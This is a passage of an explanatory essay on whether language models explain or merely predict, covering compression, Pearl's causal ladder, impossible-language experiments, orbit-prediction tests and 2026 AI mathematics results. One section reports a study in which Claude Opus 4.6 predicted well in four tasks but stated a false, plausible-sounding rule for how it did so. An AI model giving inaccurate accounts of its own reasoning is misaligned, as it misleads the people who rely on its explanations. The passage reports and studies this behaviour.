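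The analogy is relevant only to the third of the questions that the essay conflates, which is whether a predictive model explains anything to the scientists who use it. It doesn't show that a language model cannot state a correct explanation of falling apples or lacks an internal model of causes.

The history partly supports both sides on that third question. Ladyman and Nefdt point out that if Venus circles the sun inside the Earth's orbit, it should show a full set of phases like the Moon's. In Ptolemy's arrangement, it should never look full. Galileo saw the full set through his telescope in 1610. So Copernicus's idea was worth keeping before it predicted well, and it beat Ptolemy's by predicting something new, much as Douglas would expect.

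In a second example from physics, Kodner and colleagues note that mathematicians have no general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another, but neural networks have learned to predict those paths well. It would be absurd to offer such a network as a rival to Newtonian physics. The example is persuasive because everyone agrees on the laws that govern the bodies' motion. Linguists have no such agreement about the laws of language, and Piantadosi would deny that Chomsky's theory has the same standing as Newton's.

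They also examined a standard test of whether models have learned that verbs agree with their subjects. In two thirds of the sentences, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the subject is still the first noun. A model could score 100 percent with the wrong rule, by matching the verb to the first noun, so this observation does bear on what is inside a network.

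### Prediction as compression

Watumull and Chomsky's 2020 chapter is open to a different objection, because it equates explaining data with compressing them. In the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, the best code for a stream of words spends

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits on a word to which the model gave probability $p$. A word with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. Apart from the base of the logarithm, adding up these costs gives the very sum that training a language model pushes down. A better predictor of text is therefore a better compressor of it.

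A fair comparison must also count the bits needed to write down the model itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physics class records how far apples have fallen at various times. Stating the law of falling bodies takes 200 bits, and correcting its predictions takes 3 bits per measurement. A fitted neural network takes 10,000 bits to write down, but correcting its predictions takes only 2 bits per measurement.

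| Measurements | Total with the law (bits) | Total with the network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 12,000 |
| 9,800 | 29,600 | 29,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,200 | 2,010,000 |

The law gives the shorter description when there is little data, and the network does when there is a lot. Apples fall the same way in both cases. If compression were explanation, the law would explain their fall when the dataset was small and stop explaining it once the dataset was large enough.

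Real language models belong near the bottom of such a table. Ladyman and Nefdt report that Meta trained Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the entire network adds only about 0.56 bits per token, whereas storing four letters at the usual 8 bits each takes 32 bits.

Watumull and Chomsky have a good answer to part of this. The network presumably saves its extra bit by capturing something the law leaves out, such as air resistance. If a physicist could add air resistance to the law using another 100 bits, and so reduce each measurement to 2 bits, the improved law would need 2,000,300 bits for a million measurements, fewer than the network needs. So an explanation may give the shortest description once somebody has found it. But the network might equally be capturing a quirk of the class's stopwatch, and nobody could tell which from the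 totals alone.

Compression also cannot decide between the two theories of the barometer, because both fit every weather log equally well and take about as much space to write down. A simpler model can also be further from the truth. Boge and colleagues summarise work by Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, who found that when data are sparse, a more complex model can sometimes better represent the process that produced them.

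Judea Pearl suggested a way to keep the link between explanation and compression. In an interview with the software company causaLens, he described a causal model as a compact encoding that can generate answers to a whole class of questions, including counterfactual ones. On this view, an explanation compresses what would happen under other conditions as well as what did happen. This distinguishes the two barometer theories, but only by relying on the counterfactuals that compression was supposed to account for.

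### Learning about causes from text

The objections so far leave open whether a system could learn causes by getting better at prediction alone. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that language models learn them this way. A network can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" from little more than word counts. But they say it can't predict well across recipes, scientific findings and accounts of how people feel unless it learns the structure that produced the text, including causal links that researchers had thought no one could learn by passive observation.

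Suppose a network has to continue an invented line from a repair forum, "I changed the bulb and the lamp still didn't light, so I checked the". If it gives a high probability to "fuse", it has at least learned which parts people suspect once they have ruled out the bulb. Lupyan et al. add that people who learn vocabulary also learn concepts that earlier generations worked out. People without number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers, but anyone who learns the words also learns the concepts.

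The paper offers an argument supported by other people's experiments. According to the paper, the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. It is also uncertain whether networks learn in training everything that perfect prediction would require. In 2025, a network trained on planetary orbits predicted them accurately without recovering Newton's law of force.

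Pearl calls his three kinds of question, about seeing, doing and imagining, the rungs of a "ladder of causation". In his mathematics, the answers on one rung do not generally settle the questions on the rungs above. If networks learn only by observing, they apparently cannot learn what interventions do unless somebody builds in further assumptions.

In September 2023 Pearl withdrew that conclusion for language models. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he told his co-author Mackenzie (2023) that he had to reconsider his proof. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. By contrast, a network trained on records of actual firing squads could not understand a question about what would have happened if one rifleman had not fired.

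Pearl had put that question to ChatGPT. A captain signals, two soldiers shoot and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first soldier had not fired? ChatGPT first remarked on the dangers of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead, since the second soldier would have fired and one shot was enough. Pearl gave the answer an A+. The answer is weaker evidence than the grade suggests, because ChatGPT gave it only after it had "additional information" that each soldier always fires on the signal and that either shot kills. The puzzle also comes from Pearl and Mackenzie's popular 2018 book, so the training text may well have included discussions of it.

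Pearl did not think ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. He said that anyone who posed a problem about inoculation with the same structure would have to prompt it again from scratch. Zečević et al. made a similar criticism in *Causal Parrots* (2023). They conjectured that language models answer causal questions correctly when their training text states the causal facts, so the models recite causal knowledge without being causal. For example, a model could say that altitude affects temperature because many writers have said so.

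Both Pearl and Zečević et al. think that language models draw on causal information in their training text, so the dispute is now about whether a model can apply a causal structure to a case that nobody has written about. New cases can test that. Pearl also accepted that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, gets a machine to "level one and three-fourths". A chess program trained this way can tell which of two moves works better, but he thought it could infer nothing about a third move it had never tried. In a later interview with Peterman, in *Turing Award Winner*, he called language models a great surprise but remained sceptical that their technique would lead to human-level AI.

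### What philosophers and linguists said in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers have mostly moved from asking whether language models explain anything to asking what they might explain and to what degree. Ladyman and Nefdt deny that a scientific model has to represent causes or mechanisms. Their example is the thermometer, which gave precise and reliable readings decades before anyone had a successful theory of temperature. They regard language models as good models of the texts they learned from and decent models of language learning under idealised conditions, and are cautiously optimistic about them as models of language itself. They accept that successful prediction does not guarantee that a model has captured what is possible and what is not, but they take persistent success as a sign that it has.

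Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend language models but concede to Chomsky's side that the models have not matched linguistic theory in giving explanatory descriptions of language. They reject the inference that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words. They point out that people learn speech from sounds, and nobody concludes that people can represent only patterns of sound.

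On another view, some abilities may be too complicated for any explanation a person could grasp, and a good predictor might then be the best anyone can get. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton remarked in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. This view would challenge the essay more than Futrell and Mahowald's own does, but they think it is too pessimistic about language, since linguists' concepts have already helped researchers find structure inside the networks.

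*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, June 2026) draws a distinction that closely fits the essay's argument. A *how-actually* explanation identifies the mechanism that produces something, while a *how-possibly* explanation shows only one way it could come about. Suzuki and Sugawara illustrate the second kind with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own type, for example less than a third. The counters separated into blocks by type. The model undermined the belief that segregation must come from strong prejudice, although it is not reliable evidence of how any real city became segregated.

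A language model could do the same for a claim that children cannot learn some part of grammar without innate rules. If a network without those rules learns it, that casts doubt on the claim, even if the network barely resembles a child. Suzuki and Sugawara accuse Chomsky and colleagues, and Kodner and colleagues, of overlooking this use when they dismiss the models for not being how-actually explanations. They accuse Piantadosi of the opposite mistake, treating a possible way to learn language as the way people learn it.

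They set two conditions for a how-actually explanation. The model must take in the same kind of input as people and broadly predict their behaviour, and its internal workings must correspond to those of the brain at some suitable level of abstraction. They conclude that current language models fail both. For example, the models underestimate how much trouble readers have with sentences that initially suggest a wrong reading. Researchers can partly predict brain activity from a model's internal states, but a reanalysis of one such study attributed much of that success to simple features such as sentence length.

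Their distinction makes the essay's position harder to hold, because the essay defines explanation partly as saying what could and could not be the case, and a how-possibly explanation does some of that. How much it does depends on the network's training. A network that needed trillions of words shows only that the grammar can be learned from trillions of words, whereas a child has heard fewer than 100 million by about the age of 13. Suzuki and Sugawara report that networks trained on texts of 100 million words or fewer have matched much larger models on tests of grammar, though many of the best went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times.

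## Tests of language models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers first tested the essay's claims by putting single questions to ChatGPT, and later ran controlled experiments.

### Single answers in March 2023

Within days after the essay appeared, AI researchers on a machine-learning mailing list were citing ChatGPT's answers as evidence for and against it. According to Marcus, who took part, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski criticised the essay's use of falling apples as an example but offered examples that were just as anecdotal. Sejnowski held that ChatGPT gives nonsense answers to nonsense questions. Tom Dietterich, a professor of machine learning, thought that ChatGPT was competent in some areas and incoherent between them. He suggested that general causal models might fill the gaps, but asked how a system could learn them and how anyone could test whether it had.

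Geoffrey Hinton argued that a single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding. A former student of his had asked ChatGPT how many legs the rear left side of a cat has, and it answered 4. Hinton put the same question to a young man with a learning disability, who used his fingers to stand for the legs and also answered 4. That answer would be a poor reason to say the man understood nothing. Marcus replied with his comparison to a broken clock, which is a reason not to treat a single success as proof of understanding.

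If ChatGPT answers that an apple would not fall without gravity, it may be repeating a physics page. If it answers that the apple would fall anyway, it may have misread the question, and it might answer correctly a minute later. A useful test needs many new questions on which a bad method and a good one would give different answers.

### Counterfactual questions

Later researchers wrote larger sets of questions. CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, uses invented causal diagrams, so a program can calculate the right answers, as with the barometer. In one early test, accuracy on counterfactual questions was 92 percent, but the scenarios were artificial or matters of common sense, where the answer that sounds right usually is right.

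*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) removes that advantage. It uses 40 public policy cases whose effects have been established by published research, and sorts them by how intuitive those effects are. A counterintuitive case might be a new road that made journeys slower because drivers crowded onto it. Anyone who goes by what usually happens will say that traffic would have been worse without the road. The models could use causal knowledge, but they failed when this meant overriding the intuitive answer.

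Forty cases is a small sample, and people find such cases hard too. Still, this is the most relevant evidence on whether models can state correct counterfactuals, and it partly supports each side. The models did more than Roberts, Chomsky and Watumull said they could, but they failed roughly where the three predicted, in cases that look familiar but are not.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) proposes a cause. Let $T=0$ mark a factual question and $T=1$ a question with a changed premise, and let $Z$ be the rest of the question and $Y$ the answer. Training supplies examples of

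$$P(Y \mid T=0, Z)$$

but a counterfactual question requires $P(Y \mid T=1, Z)$. This seems too strong for models trained on text, since people write down plenty of what-ifs, as Pearl came to accept. But they probably write more about familiar suppositions than strange ones, which would fit the failures on unintuitive policies.

### Impossible languages

Little evidence supported the essay's claim about impossible languages. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, pointed out that Chomsky and his allies cited only one experiment, on an older type of network. Kallini's team ran their own tests on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with just over 100 million parameters. They rewrote a body of English text by various unnatural rules and trained new copies of the model from scratch on each version.

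Some rules shuffled the words of every sentence at random. Others used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, or reversed the word order. Another moved the singular or plural marker to four words after the verb, as in "They clean his very messy bookshelf P", where P marks the plural. That last rule depends on counting words, and linguists of Chomsky's school say no rule of human grammar does.

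Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was lowest for ordinary English, slightly higher for reversal and the counting rules, higher again for fixed shuffles, and highest for random shuffles. In a closer test, the networks predicted the plural marker most strongly when it directly followed the verb, though they also learned to predict it four words later. So GPT-2 did not learn all the languages equally well, but it learned the rules that matter most to Chomsky's argument nearly as well as ordinary English.

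Bolhuis and colleagues replied that randomly shuffled words have no structure and so do not form a language. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) adds that the other difficult languages are simply more complex. The first objection is right about random shuffling, which makes text harder for any learner to predict, but it doesn't apply to shuffling by a fixed rule. Anyone who knew the rule could restore the English, so an ideal learner would assign each shuffled sentence the same probability as the original. If GPT-2 does worse on the shuffled sentences, the difference must come from GPT-2 itself.

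Attempts to repeat the result in other languages gave conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on 12 languages. Throughout training, every real language except Italian had lower perplexity than all its altered versions. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the network than English with its words shuffled in groups of three, so no single level of difficulty separated possible languages from impossible ones.

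Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with versions altered in six ways. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Swapping the first and third tokens of every sentence made no difference or helped in seven of the nine languages. They tokenized the text differently and used other training settings, and they acknowledge that such choices could have changed the outcome. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 again did much better on natural language, but with only one training run for each version.

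*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) reviews work that may explain the pattern. Networks have more trouble when nearby words are less useful for predicting the next one, even if the text is equally predictable overall. Shuffling a long sentence makes nearby words less useful in this way, while swapping two neighbours has little effect. The networks do have a bias, then, but it differs from the one Chomsky attributes to children, which concerns how phrases nest.

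Size matters as well. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested much larger models and reported how far each alteration raised perplexity above that of ordinary English:

| Alteration | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle by sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
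| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Reversal of part of the sentence | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

Except for the random shuffle, the gaps shrink towards zero, which is close to what Chomsky predicted in his email to Marcus. However, the larger models had already learned English from trillions of tokens before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered text. They may have learned to convert each impossible language into English, much as an adult would solve a puzzle, which a child could not do because a child starts without a language.

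The comparison with people is also less clear than the essay suggests. Futrell and Mahowald point out that adult volunteers in a 2003 brain-imaging experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment because a brain network involving Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. Researchers cannot settle the question by raising a child on an impossible language.

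### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

Chomsky and colleagues thought that a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John is so stubborn that he won't talk to anyone. They had in mind an analogy with "John ate an apple", which becomes "John ate" when we drop the object and then means that he ate something or other. If "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" worked the same way, dropping "Bill" would leave John refusing to talk to somebody or other. In fact, the shortened sentence means that John is too stubborn for others to talk to him. They concluded that correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data".

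Generative linguists had made similar forecasts. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) recall a 2015 review article by Chomsky and others. Chomsky and his coauthors held that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the right formal structures. Neural networks have since learned several patterns that earlier statistical models failed to learn, including agreement between a verb and a distant subject.

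Raw probability is a poor measure of such learning. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a higher probability (about $2^{-49}$) than the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" ($2^{-55}$), because the grammatical sentence uses rarer words. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in a single respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is".

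These tests show whether a model follows a rule, but Roberts, Chomsky and Watumull asked for explanations of the rules. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested more directly whether models can explain rules, and in 2025 they added results for OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They wrote 120 new problems and gave them to four models. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers, and the majority decided each mark.

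One test sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted to be rid of a plaster cast or that she wanted some woman expelled. The models had to draw a tree diagram for each reading. o1 drew correct trees for 63 percent of such sentences, and no other model exceeded 33 percent.

Another task tested movement, which is what generative linguists call it when a phrase appears in one place but belongs in another. In "When do you think she will arrive?", "when" belongs with "arrive". o1 scored 93 percent and the other models scored between 20 and 27 percent. Some of the sentences had "tough-movement", as in "John is easy to please", where John is the one being pleased. "John is too stubborn to talk to" works in a closely related way, but it would make a poor test because linguists have discussed it in print since the 1980s.

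The sound problems ruled out memorised answers most firmly, because each used 40 words from an invented language. In one, with words such as "affo", "uvvilis" and "amessi", o1 worked out that consonants like f, v and s double between vowels, a rule that is rare or absent in real languages. The rule also excludes forms from the language, such as those with a single f between two vowels. o1 found the conditions under which the rule applied in 19 of the 30 problems (63 percent), while the other models did so in fewer than 14 percent.

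So o1 could produce the kind of explanations linguists give, at least much of the time. It used theories from linguists' writing, and nobody asked it to invent a better one. OpenAI had also trained it to reason step by step, so Roberts, Chomsky and Watumull could argue that it had done more than marinate in data. The three older models were trained on much the same kind of data, and they mostly failed.

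### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on prediction produces an internal model of causes. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network of 109 million parameters on this data to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

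They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. If it had been using something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its forces were badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

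where $m_1$ is one of the two masses. This law, like two of the others, doesn't mention distance at all. When the same search used forces from a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

The test was harder than it looks because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit, so the positions contain little information about a planet's mass, which the force depends on. But this cannot explain laws that leave out distance, because the distances were available to the network.

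A second experiment suggests what networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of the board game Othello, then trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, yet even the wrong ones frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. In those cases the networks had recovered enough of the board to predict a legal move without reconstructing it correctly.

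*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that the failure with orbits depended on the design of the network. The original network treated each possible position as a separate symbol, with no built-in sense that neighbouring positions are close together. With three changes, including one that corrected this, a network learned a Newtonian model. Another change limited how far back it could look. A network that sees a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it, as Kepler did. One that sees only the last few positions has to use something like

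$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $x_t$ is the position at time $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between observations and $a$ is the acceleration, which gravity determines. Both methods predict the orbit, but only the second works through the force.

These results support the essay's warning that predicting well doesn't guarantee understanding causes, but they count against the view that a predictor can never learn to understand them. The networks tested were trained only on positions or moves. Language models are trained on text that includes Newton's law, so it is still an open question whether they use the law or only repeat it.

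### Predictions and stated rules

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, compared a model's predictions with its account of how it made them. In each of 20 tasks, they gave 60 labelled points on a plane to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The labels formed a pattern such as a spiral or a checkerboard. The model had to label 400 new points and state the rule it had used.

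| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Predictions and stated rule both matched the true pattern | 6 |
| Predictions largely matched, stated rule did not | 4 |
| Neither matched | 10 |

In the middle four tasks, the model predicted well but gave a false explanation that sounded plausible. Anyone who judged it only by its predictions, or by how sensible its rule sounded, would have been misled.

The predictions fit the essay's description of a machine that extends patterns by resemblance. In these two-dimensional tasks, 91 percent of the model's predictions matched those of a simple program that copies the label of the nearest known point. The model got worse with more columns of numbers, while eight standard methods stayed level or improved. Garnelo and Czarnecki also checked for memorised data by hiding every example of one category. A method that learned only from the examples could never name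 the missing category, but the model did so almost perfectly for two famous datasets.

Garnelo and Czarnecki have developed a rival kind of model for tables, and they allowed Claude only one pass with no tools. If Claude had been allowed to write and run code, it could have applied one of the standard methods that beat it. The study therefore shows how weak Claude's unaided guesses can be, but not what a system can do when it can test its guesses.

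### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous questions about what can and cannot be the case. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, most points have four neighbours at that distance, which gives nearly $2n$ pairs. Erdős thought no arrangement could make the number grow much faster than $n$, but the model showed that some can. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

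By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns functions $F$ that turn $n$ numbers into $n$ others using only addition and multiplication. It says that if the determinant

$$\det\left(\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

is a constant other than zero, then another function of the same type reverses $F$. To refute it, one needs a single $F$ that meets the condition and has no such inverse, for instance because it sends two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

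In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis says that a certain infinite set of numbers connected with the primes all lie on one line. Computers had checked that trillions of them do, but only a proof could show that all of them do. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

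The essay described thought as making conjectures and correcting errors, and this work fits that description well. A system proposes a construction or a step, and a mathematician or a program like Lean rejects it if it is wrong. But the success goes against the essay's forecast that the predictions of machine learning systems would "always" be superficial and dubious, and its claim that ChatGPT and similar systems could not distinguish the possible from the impossible. Watumull and Chomsky had looked to programs built on generative grammars for machines that could explain, but these results came from language models.

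The essay made its forecast about machine learning in general. Its defenders could reasonably make a narrower claim, that next-word prediction alone did not achieve these results, because the systems had further training and ways to check their work. They could add that Alpöge guided the Riemann proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

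A proof also differs from the causal explanation of the falling apple. It shows that something must be true given certain axioms, and nobody can move one of Riemann's numbers off its line to see what happens to the primes. Some proofs give little idea of why a theorem holds, even to people who accept every step, and the first version of this proof ran to 17 million lines, according to Understanding AI. In the apple example, Aristotle's theory and Einstein's may each be internally consistent, so somebody has to observe the world or intervene in it to find out which one describes falling apples.
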